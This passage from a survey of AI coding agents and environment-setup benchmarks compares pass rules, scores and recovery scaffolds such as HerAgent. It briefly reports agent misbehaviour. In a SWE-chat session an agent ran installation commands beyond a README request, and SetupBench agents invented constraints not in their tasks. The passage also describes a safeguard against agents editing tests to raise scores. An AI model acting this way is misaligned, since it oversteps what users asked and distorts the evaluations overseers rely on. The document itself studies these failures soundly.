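Other researchers sort whole pull requests by purpose. A common scheme has separate labels for changes to the build, changes to CI, and "chores", a loose group of maintenance tasks. Sohail and colleagues used these labels, as did the researchers behind *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025). The results depend heavily on what each study counts:

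| Study | What it counts | Share of agents' pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist and Zhang | Adds a new dependency | 1.3% | 57.4% (72.5% for all) |
| Ghaleb | Changes CI configuration | 7.1% | 67.8% (71.8% for the rest) |
| Ghammam and Almukhtar | Changes a build file | Not given | 61.4% |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | Changes application code and deployment files together | About 4.5% of merged pull requests | Does not apply |
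| Sohail and colleagues | Build, CI or chore, Copilot only | 4.4% | Not given for the group |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | Build, CI or chore | 20.7% | Not given for the group |

The last two rows use the same labels, but their figures differ by a factor of almost five. Sohail and colleagues included only issues that developers had assigned to Copilot, and people may rarely write an issue for a routine chore. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* gives a share of 21.2% for people's own pull requests, close to the agents' 20.7%. The paper treats this as a sign of human-level performance, but similar shares don't show that agents do the work as well as people.

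Repairing a broken build seems to be a less common reason to call on an agent. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's platform for cloud agents, and 1.9% of them, about 12,000, were started by a failed CI run. Some of those runs probably failed because of an ordinary bug, and developers can also report a broken build in an issue or comment, so the true share of build repairs could be lower or higher than 1.9%.

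Build problems also stop some of the agents' own work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed 21 (6.9%) of a sample of rejected agent fixes because the build or automated tests failed. Another 23 failed because of the agent's provider, such as Copilot reaching its request limit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) also reports more CI and test failures among unmerged pull requests. A failing test can have many causes, so neither result isolates environment problems.

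Pull requests are an incomplete record of setup. Installing a package, starting a database or setting an environment variable changes the machine but not the repository. An agent could spend an hour getting the tests to run and then submit a one-line fix. It could also raise a version number in a dependency file without having any trouble with setup. Researchers need a record of the session to see how much setup an agent does.

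### Who prepares the machine for a deployed agent

Some agents run on cloud machines that the vendor provides. On GitHub's platform, the agent used this way is nearly always Copilot's coding agent, although developers can also choose Claude or Codex. Richards and colleagues explain that every session runs in a fresh sandbox. The 363,624 tasks in AgentLogs had an average of 1.7 sessions each, and each session needed a working environment.

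The packages in a fresh sandbox can come from a saved machine image or from a setup script written for the repository. In both cases, someone has already worked out the installation, so the agent is in much the same position as in a prepared container. If there is no image or script, or if it lacks something, the agent has to install the missing packages itself during the session.

Public logs give only a partial view of how often each of these happens. Richards and colleagues put 14.2% of the agents' tool calls in a "setup and progress" category, which combines preparation with progress updates and counts calls rather than minutes. Sohail and colleagues found that Copilot sets up its environment at the start of every session, before it records any reasoning. In their example, these first steps start the servers that provide Copilot's tools but don't install any of the project's packages.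 Fixed steps therefore prepare at least part of the environment, but the example doesn't show who installs the rest.

Session length puts a rough upper limit on installation time. Half of Copilot's first sessions in the study lasted less than 14.9 minutes, including all the reading, editing and testing, so any installation during those sessions took much less than the two hours that Storks and colleagues needed. Copilot may install packages faster than people do, these repositories may have been easier to set up, or most of the environment may already have been ready. Sohail and colleagues left out 49 pull requests in which at least one Copilot session timed out or stopped with an error before doing any work. If broken environments caused some of these failures, the remaining sessions make setup look slightly easier than it was.

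Other agents run on the developer's own computer and use whatever is already installed there. The largest public collection of such sessions with full logs is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Commands that build or run code or manage packages made up 5.9% of the agents' tool calls. This figure includes every use of `python`, `npm` and `make`, whether to install a package or to run a program or test, but excludes Docker commands. Installation probably accounts for well under 5.9% of the calls, though a single call can take many minutes.

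In one SWE-chat session, a user asked an agent to update a README, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to install a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent did, which could easily include sessions that failed because the project never ran. Some other collections can't be used to answer this question. For example, the public version of *TraceLab* (2026), which covers Claude Code and Codex, leaves out the text of messages and commands to protect users' privacy.

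### When a configured machine is realistic

A prepared container is a fair model of a common situation. A developer who has worked on a project for months already has a machine that runs it, and an agent can start there. A cloud agent also starts in a working environment once someone has written a setup script that works. For these users, a benchmark that adds installation to every task would measure work that the agent seldom has to do. The pull request studies partly support this defence of prepared containers, since most changes made by agents leave the project's dependencies and build files alone.

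The defence is weaker when the person giving the task has never run the project, as with the students in the study by Storks and colleagues, or a developer who wants to fix one bug in an unfamiliar library. A company that tries an agent on an old internal system may have no one left who remembers how to build it. Even a configured machine may need more setup if the task is to upgrade a dependency, because the upgrade can break the environment.

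Another consideration is how often people reuse an environment. Suppose that working out an installation takes two hours, and that each agent session afterwards lasts 15 minutes. The share of the total time that goes into setup then falls quickly:

| Sessions after setup | Time in sessions | Share of total time spent on setup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 89% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 100 | 25 hours | 7% |

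The middle row is close to the average for AgentLogs, which has about 16 sessions per repository. The two-hour figure comes from people installing research code, so the percentages are only an illustration. They would all be lower for an agent that installs projects quickly. Starting every session in a fresh sandbox would raise them slightly, because rerunning the installation takes machine time, but no one would have to work out the steps again.

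Usage records also reflect which work people choose to give agents. Richards and colleagues found tasks on GitHub's agent platform in only 2.18% of the public repositories with at least 10 stars that they checked, and they do not establish how these repositories differ from the rest. Projects that are easy to install may be overrepresented, since people may give up on an agent that can't run the tests. Developers may also handle upgrades and broken builds themselves because they expect an agent to fail at them. If so, the small share of setup work in these records is partly a result of what agents could do in 2025 and 2026. If agents become reliable at setup, people may give them more of it, and configured machines would cover a smaller part of what agents do.

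## Benchmarks that ask only for a working environment

Some benchmarks test only environment setup. The agent receives a repository with no prepared environment and is scored on whether the environment it builds works. These benchmarks are the most direct way to estimate *r*, the share of unprepared repositories that an agent can set up by itself. This share was the main unknown in the earlier calculation for 1,000 repositories.

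Researchers disagree about what counts as a working environment, so each benchmark has its own pass rule. The most lenient rules require little more than installing the right packages, while the strictest requires a test that fails before a bug fix and passes after it. The first results come mostly from 2024 and 2025 models and are now out of date. Li and colleagues have since scored between 80% and 94% on four of these benchmarks with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. The early papers are still useful for understanding the pass rules.

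### Imports that resolve and code that compiles

A Python environment can pass EnvBench before anyone has run the project's code. The evaluator uses pyright, a tool that reads source code without executing it, and counts the import statements whose package pyright cannot find. A repository passes if the agent's script finishes without an error and this count is zero. EnvBench also covers Java and Kotlin, whose programs run on the Java virtual machine (JVM). Those projects pass if they build with `mvn compile` or `gradle build`. (Gradle's `build` command normally runs a project's tests too, so the 397 Gradle projects may face a stricter check than the 268 Maven ones.)

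Eliseeva and colleagues chose these checks because they are lighter than running test suites, which made it practical to include 994 repositories. They acknowledge that the checks can miss problems that appear only at run time. The broken Flask applications of 2023 would probably have passed them, since Werkzeug was installed and lacked only a function that Flask needed.

The 994 repositories are what remained after several filters:

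| Filter | Python | JVM |
|---|---|---|
| Active projects with a permissive licence and at least 1,000 commits, 10 contributors, 10 issues and 10 stars | 2,590 | 1,688 |
| Files for exactly one supported package manager or build tool in the main folder | 743 | 1,487 |
| No Docker files | 391 | 977 |
| Not already set up by a simple script | 329 | 665 |

The last filter removed the 62 Python and 309 JVM repositories that the simple scripts had set up, along with three JVM repositories that the researchers could not process.

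The second filter removed the most Python projects (71%), because they had either no supported configuration file or several. The final set contains 13% of the original Python projects and 39% of the JVM projects. EnvBench therefore consists of repositories whose files look conventional but that don't install in the conventional way.

Both containers run Ubuntu 22.04 with common tools already installed, so the agent starts with more than a bare system. The Python container has every Python version from 3.8 to 3.13 and the package managers Poetry, uv, pipenv and conda. The JVM container has Java 11, Maven, Gradle, Node.js and the Android development kit. Eliseeva and colleagues included the Android kit because every approach struggled to install it in preliminary experiments. The agent still has to choose the right versions and find missing packages.

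The evaluation covered three approaches, each with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The simplest uses a single request, which gives the model the README and configuration files and asks for a script. The second is a version of Installamatic, an agent described below, without its usual ability to repair a failed script. The third, the Bash Agent, can run up to 30 commands, and its final script consists of those that finished without an error.

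| Approach, with GPT-4o | Python | JVM |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | 18 of 329 (5.47%) | 57 of 665 (8.57%) |
| Installamatic without repair | 16 of 329 (4.86%) | 9 of 665 (1.35%) |
| Bash Agent | 22 of 329 (6.69%) | 196 of 665 (29.47%) |

Being able to respond to error messages made a large difference on the JVM projects. When GPT-4o wrote the script in one request, 81% of the scripts stopped with an error, often because they called a tool that was not on the machine. The Bash Agent could install the missing tool or try another, and only 18% of its scripts stopped with an error.

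On the Python projects, 310 of the Bash Agent's 329 scripts finished without an error, but only 22 of those repositories passed. In the other 288, at least one import was still missing.

Some of those environments may have been usable. Eliseeva and colleagues give the example of tablib, a library for tabular data with optional packages for different file formats. With GPT-4o mini, the Bash Agent installed all of the optional packages. The single-request script installed the library without errors but left them out. A user who needed only the core library could have worked in that environment, but EnvBench counts every unresolved import.

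### How far the rule and the selection lower EnvBench scores

Two EnvBench researchers with professional Python experience wrote setup scripts for 30 randomly chosen Python repositories to see how well a person could do. All 30 scripts ran to the end, but only 20 repositories (66.7%) passed. Six of the ten failures had just one or two unresolved imports, while one had 248.

The causes included a leftover Python 2 module in a Python 3 project and imports determined at runtime, which pyright cannot follow. Code like this can fail the check even when the rest of the project works. No agent passed any of the ten repositories on which the experts failed.

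The rule therefore limits the score. If two thirds is the most that anyone can reach, the Bash Agent's 6.69% is about 10% of the achievable total. Because the sample is small, with 20 successes out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for that limit is about 49% to 81%, which would put the agent at between 8% and 14% of the achievable total. Even with this correction, the agents did poorly, and the best passed three of the same 30 repositories.

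The selection of repositories also lowers the scores, because EnvBench leaves out everything that the simple scripts could install. Suppose that the Bash Agent would also have set up all of those easier repositories. Its rates would then be

- Python: (62 + 22) / 391 = 84 / 391, or about 21%
- JVM: (309 + 196) / 974 = 505 / 974, or about 52%

The JVM total is 974 instead of 977 because it excludes the three repositories that the researchers could not process.

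This assumption favors the agent, which sometimes did worse than the simple scripts on the repositories where the researchers tested both. Among the 228 Python repositories where both scripts ran to the end, the agent's script left fewer missing imports than the simple script in 71 and more in 38. On the JVM projects, 18% of the agent's scripts stopped with an error, compared with 1.35% for the simple script. If the agent solved 80% of the easy repositories instead of all of them, the corrected rates would be about 18% for Python and 46% for the JVM. A user could get close to the higher figures by trying the simple script first and calling the agent only when the script fails.

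The correction raises the highest possible score for Python as well. A perfect agent would pass all 62 easy repositories and, judging by the experts' sample, about 219 of the 329 hard ones, for a total of 281 out of 391, or 72%. The Bash Agent's corrected score of 21% is still less than a third of that.

### Tests that pytest can find

*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that builds environments for Python repositories. The agent selects the Python version, installs the dependencies, resolves conflicts and writes a Dockerfile. A repository passes if the Dockerfile builds and pytest, the most common Python test tool, can find the project's tests.

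The usual command for this is `pytest --collect-only`, which imports every test file and lists the tests without running them. Because the imports execute, this check catches some failures that pyright misses. Collection fails, for instance, if a test file imports an application that stops on its first line, as in the Flask example.

However, collection doesn't start any services. Tests that need a database usually connect to it in a fixture, which is code that pytest runs just before a test. Fixtures don't run during collection, so pytest can list database tests on a machine without a database.

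With GPT-4o, Repo2Run succeeded on 361 of 420 repositories (86.0%). According to Li and colleagues, a repository counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. They report 22.1% for a version that gets a single try. The agent saves the container's state before each command so it can undo failed ones, but this rollback improved the result by only 3.1%. Most of the gain must have come from other parts of the system, such as being able to read an error and try something else. SWE-agent, a scaffold for general coding work, reached 9.0% with the same model.

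Repo2Run's score of 86.0% and the Bash Agent's 6.69% on EnvBench are not directly comparable, because they differ in the success rule, the repositories and the number of attempts. Under Repo2Run's rule, a missing package matters only if a test file needs it, whereas under EnvBench's rule, one missing package is enough to fail even if no test file needs it. EnvBench also removed its easiest repositories.

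### At least one passing test

Milliken, Kang and Yoo (2024), in *Beyond pip install*, also run the tests. Their agent, Installamatic, looks for installation instructions in a repository, then writes a Dockerfile that installs the project and runs its test suite. The installation counts as successful if at least one test passes.

They considered requiring every test to pass but rejected the idea, because tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the installation, such as a missing password for an outside service. They admit that their own rule can accept an incomplete installation, because if parts of a project have different requirements, one part can pass a test while another cannot start.

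The benchmark has 40 popular Python repositories, ten from each of four ranges of GitHub stars, all with a test folder. Milliken and colleagues first installed every project themselves and classified the steps, finding 31 different combinations of installation and testing methods. The relevant instructions were scattered, appearing in files named "contributing" in 40% of the repositories and in README files in only 35%.

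With GPT-4o mini, Installamatic set up 21 of the 40 repositories at least once in ten attempts (52.5%, although the abstract gives 55%). The average success rate over all attempts was 28.8%, which is a better guide for someone who plans to run the agent once. The agent failed all ten times on 19 repositories and succeeded in a little over half of its attempts, on average, on the other 21.

The agent could revise its Dockerfile up to twice after an error. Only 10.5% of all attempts succeeded on the first version. One revision raised the total to 21.3%, and a second raised it to 28.8%. Milliken and colleagues suggest that further revisions might help, but an attempt already took more than eight minutes on average, and the longest took almost 80.

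In a separate experiment, Installamatic received all the relevant documents, so it didn't have to search. The average success rate rose to 34.7%, but probably mostly because this figure covers only the 34 repositories that had relevant documents. Among the others, Installamatic had installed just one project, tqdm. Its original average on the 34 repositories must therefore have been between 31% and 34%, so providing the documents added no more than about four percentage points.

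The instructions were sometimes incomplete. The tests for NoneBot2, a chatbot framework, need the installation option `--all-extras`, which the documentation doesn't mention. In other cases the agent followed the wrong instructions. FastAPI's README explains how to install the web framework in order to use it, and Installamatic followed those steps even though its task was to run FastAPI's own tests, which need additional packages.

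Some failures also came from the benchmark's time limit, which gave each Dockerfile 30 minutes to build and finish its tests. For Qlib, a platform for financial research, this meant running only the faster tests, which the project itself did not require.

### When an incomplete environment finds fewer tests

A stricter approach is to score the share of tests that pass, but the score then depends on which tests are counted. Suppose a project has 100 tests split equally among ten files, and four of the files need a package that the agent did not install. Pytest finds only the 60 tests in the other six files, and if all 60 pass, the agent scores 100%. If another agent installs the missing package, pytest finds all 100 tests. If 90 of them pass, that agent scores only 90%, even though it built the better environment.

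With this fault, a worse environment makes the evaluation easier to pass because fewer tests count toward the score. Rejecting any environment that produces a collection error catches only some of these cases, because developers can tell pytest to skip a test file when an optional package is missing, and collection then finishes without an error.

In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) avoid the fault by fixing the number of tests in advance. They took 100 Python repositories from EnvBench and 100 from RATBench, the benchmark that accompanies RAT, favoring those that an agent could not configure within ten steps. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, use Claude Opus 5 to build an environment for each repository, with the goal of having pytest find as many tests as possible.

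An environment had to meet three conditions before its count became official:

- Pytest collected the tests without an error on two separate runs.
- Both runs produced exactly the same list of tests.
- Every file that belonged to the repository was unchanged, so the agent could not improve the result by editing or removing tests.

Claude Code made three independent attempts of up to an hour each, and Pan and colleagues kept the largest count that met the conditions. The accepted sessions took a median of seven minutes and cost $1.05 per repository.

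If *D* is the fixed count for a repository and *p* is the number of tests that pass in an agent's environment, the repository's score is

min(*p*, *D*) / *D*.

The minimum caps the score at 100% if an agent finds more tests than Claude Code did. The final result is the average over all 200 repositories, so a small project counts as much as a large one.

Pan and colleagues compared their system, Graph2Env, with six others. Graph2Env keeps a graph of everything a repository needs, from packages to services, and marks what is already in place. Every system used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash except pipreqs, which lists packages by scanning import statements. The Claude Code row therefore measures Anthropic's scaffold with a non-Anthropic model.

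| System | Pytest finds tests without errors | Share of the fixed test count that passes |
|---|---|---|
| pipreqs | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% |
| RAT | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| SWE-agent | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% |

The middle column uses the same rule as Repo2Run's own benchmark. Repo2Run scored 86.0% on that benchmark but 42.5% on this one, despite using a newer model here. The repositories in this set are deliberately harder, and the evaluation allows each system one final environment instead of the best of three. The drop is a reason not to treat 86.0% as Repo2Run's success rate on Python projects in general.

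Claude Code and Graph2Env both score about 21 points lower on running tests than on finding them. Running the tests exposes problems that finding them overlooks. In the environments that Graph2Env had built successfully, 55.6% of the failing tests stopped with an error that usually meant a service, such as a PostgreSQL database, was not running. Another 21.9% had an error that usually pointed to missing configuration, such as an environment variable.

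The ranking can also change with the rule. SWE-agent scores higher than RAT when pytest only has to find the tests, but lower when the tests have to pass. Pipreqs scores higher in the right-hand column than in the middle one, which is possible because a repository with a collection error can still have some tests that run and pass.

A fixed test count corrects the denominator but leaves the maximum score unknown. Pan and colleagues told Claude Code not to start databases or other services, because collecting tests doesn't require them. They therefore counted the tests without finding out how many would pass in a complete environment. A test that is broken or needs a private password stays in the total, although no agent could pass it. Like EnvBench's Python score, the 59.3% needs an expert comparison to show how far it is from the best possible result.

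### Results that match the project's own test logs

A benchmark can avoid this problem by using continuous integration logs, which record how a project's tests performed on a machine its developers configured. If five of 400 tests failed there, an agent's environment doesn't have to pass those five.

*You Name It, I Run It* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) uses such logs to evaluate ExecutionAgent, which writes a Dockerfile and a script that builds a project and runs its tests. The benchmark has 50 projects, ten each for Python, Java, C, C++ and JavaScript. Bouzenia and Pradel check whether each project builds, whether its test suite runs, and how far the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests differ from those in the log.

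With GPT-4o mini, ExecutionAgent ran the test suites of 33 of the 50 projects (66%). Its results differed from the logs by an average of 7.5%, so not all 33 successes were exact matches. Each project took an average of 74 minutes, with five running in parallel, and cost $0.16 in model use. Li and colleagues report that a single-shot version succeeded on 10% of projects and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, on 8%.

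The comparison with logs is demanding but hard to scale because, as Eliseeva and colleagues point out, people have to inspect the results to decide whether a build or test run succeeded. It also works only for projects with available logs. These projects may be easier than average to set up, since they have CI files that describe their setup, and such files greatly helped SetUpAgent. Equal totals can occasionally hide a difference, for example when one test wrongly fails and another wrongly passes.

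### A command written for each task

All the rules so far apply the same check to every repository in a language. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Moghaddam, 2025) instead gives each of its 93 tasks its own success command, a single line of Bash that tests whether the machine does what the task requires. In one task, the agent has to start Apache Cassandra, a database, from its source repository. The success command uses Cassandra's administration tool to check the database's status.

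SetupBench has the barest starting state among these benchmarks. The agent begins in a minimal Linux container and has to install everything else, including the language runtime. The tasks fall into four groups:

| Type of task | Number | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repository setup | 54 | Install and start a project, across seven language ecosystems |
| Dependency resolution | 16 | Resolve a conflict between packages |
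| Database setup | 15 | Configure one of five database systems |
| Background services | 8 | Get supporting services to run, sometimes several together |

The database tasks come with files that the evaluator copies into the container. According to the instructions in GitHub's *Setup Bench*, five of these tasks also have a script that changes the machine before the agent starts. Other setup benchmarks rarely include such work, since neither pyright nor pytest's collection step needs a running database.

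Arora and colleagues tested OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, with several models. It completed between 38.9% and 57.4% of the repository tasks (21 to 31 of 54), depending on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, at an average cost of $10.20 per task, while GPT-4.1 completed 46.3% at $2.20 per task. On the database tasks, the success rate ranged from 20.0% to 53.3% (three to eight of 15), so a single task changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

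Arora and colleagues identify three recurring kinds of failure:

- Agents installed only part of the development tools. A project might start, for example, while the program that runs its tests is still missing.
- Agents invented constraints that were not in the task and then worked to satisfy them.
- Agents made changes that did not last. A tool that an agent adds to the search path in its own shell session is no longer available when a person opens a new terminal.

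The third failure matters most when a person takes over from the agent, because the agent's own commands may all have succeeded. An abstract score cannot distinguish these causes, so *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* grades an agent's individual steps.

The agents were also inefficient, with between 38% and 89% of their actions unnecessary compared with the best sequence a person could follow. That is a severe standard, since the best sequence is obvious only to someone who already knows the answer. A developer new to the project would also open irrelevant files, so the figure doesn't establish that agents waste more effort than people do.

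A task-specific command can be stricter or more lenient than a test suite, depending on what the task's author wrote. A command that starts the application and reads a record from the database checks several layers at once, while almost any installation passes if the command only prints a version number. SetupBench's basic procedure also has no replay step, because the evaluator runs the success command in the agent's own container at the end.

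### A test that detects a particular bug

In *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents must build the kind of environment that a bug-fixing benchmark such as SWE-bench needs. The agent receives a repository, an issue description and the correct fix. It must produce a Docker environment and a test script that fails on the original code and passes on the corrected code.

The benchmark has 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine programming languages. Fu and colleagues chose repositories with 1,000 to 1,500 stars to avoid famous projects, and all the fixes were made after 31 July 2025. They ran each submitted test three times in case its result was unstable.

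DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 37.7%. Kimi-K2 scored 37.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 35.5% and GPT-5 mini 34.1%. All four used SWE-Builder, a scaffold in which separate agents explore the repository, write the Dockerfile, write the tests and analyse errors. These results are from December 2025, and *Speculative Forking* (2026) has since used the same 334 tasks to compare newer systems.

The scaffold affected scores more than the model did. Across the same ten models, SWE-Builder averaged 30.6% and RepoLaunch 8.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to SWE-Builder's ability to send work back for repair after a failed test. They also had to extend RepoLaunch to automate two steps that people had originally done by hand, so its score partly reflects a use its developers had not designed it for.

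Success varied just as widely between languages. SWE-Builder averaged 54.5% for Go, 41% for JavaScript and 37% for Python, but only 16% for Rust and 11% for both C++ and Java. Go has a standard way of managing packages and running tests, while C++ and Rust projects more often depend on system libraries and particular compiler versions. But each language has only about four or five repositories, so one project that is hard to set up can lower a language's score considerably.

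A failure in Multi-Docker-Eval can mean that the agent wrote a bad test, even if it installed everything correctly. Fu and colleagues give the average outcomes for SWE-Builder:

| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The test fails before the fix and passes after it | 30.6% |
| The Docker image does not build | 36.1% |
| The agent produces no usable test script | 18.1% |
| The test wrongly passes on the original code | 12.7% |
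| The test cannot run because a dependency is missing | 2.6% |

A test that wrongly passes on the original code still shows that the environment can run a test. If those tasks are added to the successes, agents produced an environment that could run a test in 43% of tasks. If every task without a usable script also had a working environment, the share would be about 61%. The agents therefore probably set up a working environment in between 43% and 61% of tasks, well above the headline average.

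Fu and colleagues also marked 67 of the issues as easy because a few standard commands could prepare the repository. SWE-Builder solved only 39% of these and 28% of the hard ones. The corrected EnvBench rates assume that an agent solves every easy repository, so this result is another reason to treat them with caution. Part of the shortfall comes from poor test scripts, and EnvBench doesn't require test scripts, but an agent can evidently fail even where the standard commands would work.

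### One environment under every rule

An imaginary online shop written in Python has 400 tests. Of these, 240 check calculations such as prices and taxes. Another 120 need a PostgreSQL database. The last 40 check a feature that exports orders to a spreadsheet. That feature needs an optional package, and the test file for those 40 tests makes pytest skip them if the package is missing.

An agent installs pytest and all the required packages but leaves out the optional package and never starts PostgreSQL. Its script runs without errors on a clean machine. All 400 tests pass on the developers' CI machine.

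| Benchmark or measure | What the evaluator finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EnvBench | The export code imports a package that is not there | Fail |
| Repo2Run | Pytest lists 360 tests without an error | Pass |
| Installamatic | 240 tests pass, and one would be enough | Pass |
| Share of the tests that pytest found | 240 of 360 pass | 67% |
| Share of the fixed test count | 240 of 400 pass | 60% |
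| ExecutionAgent | The test suite runs, but 160 fewer tests pass than in the CI log | Runs, but the results differ |
| SetupBench, with a command that loads a product from the database | The shop cannot reach PostgreSQL | Fail |
| Multi-Docker-Eval, for a bug in the tax calculation | A good test fails before the fix and passes after it | Pass |
| Multi-Docker-Eval, for a bug in a database query | The test fails both times | Fail |

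The environment fails the rule that is supposedly most lenient but passes a much stricter one. The rules can only be ranked roughly because they test different things. EnvBench checks every import in the code, including those that no test uses, but not whether the database is running. Multi-Docker-Eval covers only what affects one bug.

Small changes to the environment can reverse these verdicts. If the agent adds the optional package, EnvBench accepts the environment, although 120 tests still fail because there is no database. If the agent instead starts PostgreSQL by hand and fills it with products, SetupBench's command succeeds. But a person who later runs the agent's script on a new machine would have no database, because the script doesn't set one up.

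An estimate of *r* should reflect whether the agent could run the tests for the bug it has to fix. A pass under Installamatic's rule is weak evidence of this, since the passing test may be unrelated to the bug. Multi-Docker-Eval checks this most directly, but its score understates *r* whenever an agent builds a sound environment and then writes a poor test.

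## How newer models and better recovery changed the results

A better score on a setup benchmark can come from a better model or from a better scaffold around it. Researchers can tell the two apart by rerunning the same tasks and changing only the model or only the scaffold.

In February 2026, Li and colleagues tested the effects of a newer model and of error recovery on 96 Python repositories from EnvBench, using EnvBench's own pass rule. They first asked models to write a setup script without running anything, with five tries per repository. Under these conditions, the newer GPT-5 did only slightly better than GPT-4o, succeeding on 9 repositories compared with 7. PIPer, a small model trained for setup, succeeded on 8. They then put GPT-5 in a scaffold that ran each script, showed the model the errors and let it make repairs. With a single try per repository, GPT-5 succeeded on 42.

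The 42 successes (44%) also show that EnvBench's first results are dated, since every agent in the original study passed fewer than 7% of the Python repositories.

Li and colleagues called this scaffold HerAgent and later published a different system under the same name. From here on, HerAgent means the later system.

### How HerAgent recovers from a late error

Li and colleagues explain the design with DataHub, a data catalogue that combines Java services, Python tools and a JavaScript frontend. An agent successfully installs version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. But Node 17 comes with version 3 of the cryptography library OpenSSL, which lacks an old hashing method that the frontend's build tool needs. The failure appears seven commands later, when the agent tries to build and start the frontend.

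A scaffold that undoes only the last command leaves Node 17 in place. In the DataHub example, the agent then runs a dozen more commands to clean up. A scaffold that rewrites the whole script removes Node 17, but it also removes the system packages that were fine, and the new script may contain other mistakes.

HerAgent divides the work into blocks. A block is a group of commands that does one job, such as installing a language runtime, together with a check of the result. Setup then goes as follows:

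1. The agent reads the repository with commands that change nothing, looking for build files and tests.
2. The model writes all the blocks and their checks. DataHub needs four: system packages and languages, local services and Node, the frontend's packages, and a test that the frontend starts.
3. HerAgent runs the first block and its check. If both succeed, it saves a checkpoint, which is an image of the container at that point, and moves to the next block.
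4. If a block fails, HerAgent attempts a local repair. It tries a fix in the running container and writes a successful fix into the block's script. It then reruns the block from the previous checkpoint and keeps the fix only if that works. The limit is 20 repairs per attempt.
5. If the logs point to an earlier block, HerAgent rolls back to the checkpoint before that block and discards the later ones. For DataHub, it keeps the system packages, changes the Node version in the second block and reruns everything from there.
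6. At the end, HerAgent replays all the blocks in a clean container and accepts the setup only if they succeed again.

Rollback was the least used part of the design. Li and colleagues count 20 cases across four benchmarks, 14 of which ended in success. Local repair was routine, and on three of the four benchmarks more than 60% of the successful runs needed at least one.

### How much HerAgent gained

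For each benchmark, Li and colleagues ran HerAgent with the older model that an earlier agent had used, and then with GPT-5.4. The first three score columns use each study's own method of counting attempts. The last column averages HerAgent's three separate runs.

| Benchmark and older model | Earlier agent | HerAgent, older model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, average single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
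| Installamatic, 40 repositories (GPT-4o mini) | 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 80% |
| SetupBench, 54 repository tasks (GPT-4.1) | 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 73% |
| ExecutionAgent, 50 projects (GPT-4o mini) | 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 67% |
| Repo2Run, 420 repositories (GPT-4o) | 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% | 82% |

HerAgent's main scores count a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so they are higher than a user should expect from a single run. But its advantage over Installamatic is larger than the table suggests, because Installamatic had ten attempts per repository. Only 28.8% of Installamatic's individual attempts succeeded, while HerAgent averaged 69% with the same model.

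HerAgent's advantage may be smaller on SetupBench. Its three runs with GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, 63.0% and 64.8%, while the earlier agent, OpenHands, scored 46.3%. Li and colleagues don't say how many runs the OpenHands figure represents. If it comes from a single run, the average gain is about 12 percentage points instead of 24.

The differences between runs are a reason for caution. With GPT-4o on the 420 Repo2Run repositories, the first run succeeded on 56.9% and the next two on 76.7% and 78.1%. With that many repositories, a gap of about 20 points is too large to be chance, so something besides the model's randomness probably changed after the first run.

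With the older models, HerAgent leads by two projects out of 50 and five out of 420 on the other two benchmarks. These results don't establish that it succeeds more often than ExecutionAgent or Repo2Run.

HerAgent had lower model fees. On Repo2Run's benchmark, the average fee fell from $3.56 to $0.42 per repository. On SetupBench, it fell from $2.20 with OpenHands to $0.12 with HerAgent, and HerAgent cost only $0.30 even with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude the cost of the machines.

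### Which parts of the recovery method matter

To see what each part contributes, Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of HerAgent and repeated the SetupBench tasks with GPT-5.4:

| Version of HerAgent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 90.7% |
| Runs one command at a time, with repairs saved in the script | 77.8% |
| Rewrites a failed block instead of repairing it | 74.1% |
| Runs one command at a time and undoes failed commands | 53.7% |
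| Splits the script mechanically into eight chunks | 48.1% |
| Rewrites the whole script after a failure | 46.3% |
| Repairs the running container but doesn't save the repairs | 25.9% |

The version in the last row completed all its blocks in the running container on 66.7% of tasks. Only 37.0% of tasks still worked after replay, and fewer passed the benchmark's own check. Looking only at the agent's container would have missed most of this problem.

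Saving repairs matters more than using blocks. An agent that ran commands one at a time and saved its repairs passed 42 of the 54 tasks (77.8%), at $0.17 and five minutes per task. The complete system passed 49, but cost $0.31 and took 21 minutes per task. The simpler version would be the better choice for many users.

GPT-5.4 scored 46.3% when it had to rewrite the whole script after each failure, the same score OpenHands got with GPT-4.1. A poor recovery method can therefore cancel the benefit of a newer model. However, Li and colleagues built the reduced versions from a system whose parts they had designed to work together, so a scaffold designed for rewriting whole scripts might do better.

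Most of the remaining failures involve packages. Li and colleagues classified 904 failure records from runs with old and new models. Missing dependencies accounted for 45.6% and conflicts between dependencies for 17.5%. Mistakes in the agent's own scripts and running the wrong check for the project each accounted for 12.5%.

### Reusing earlier fixes

HerAgent starts each repository with no information from earlier ones, while other systems keep such information because the same problems recur in many projects.

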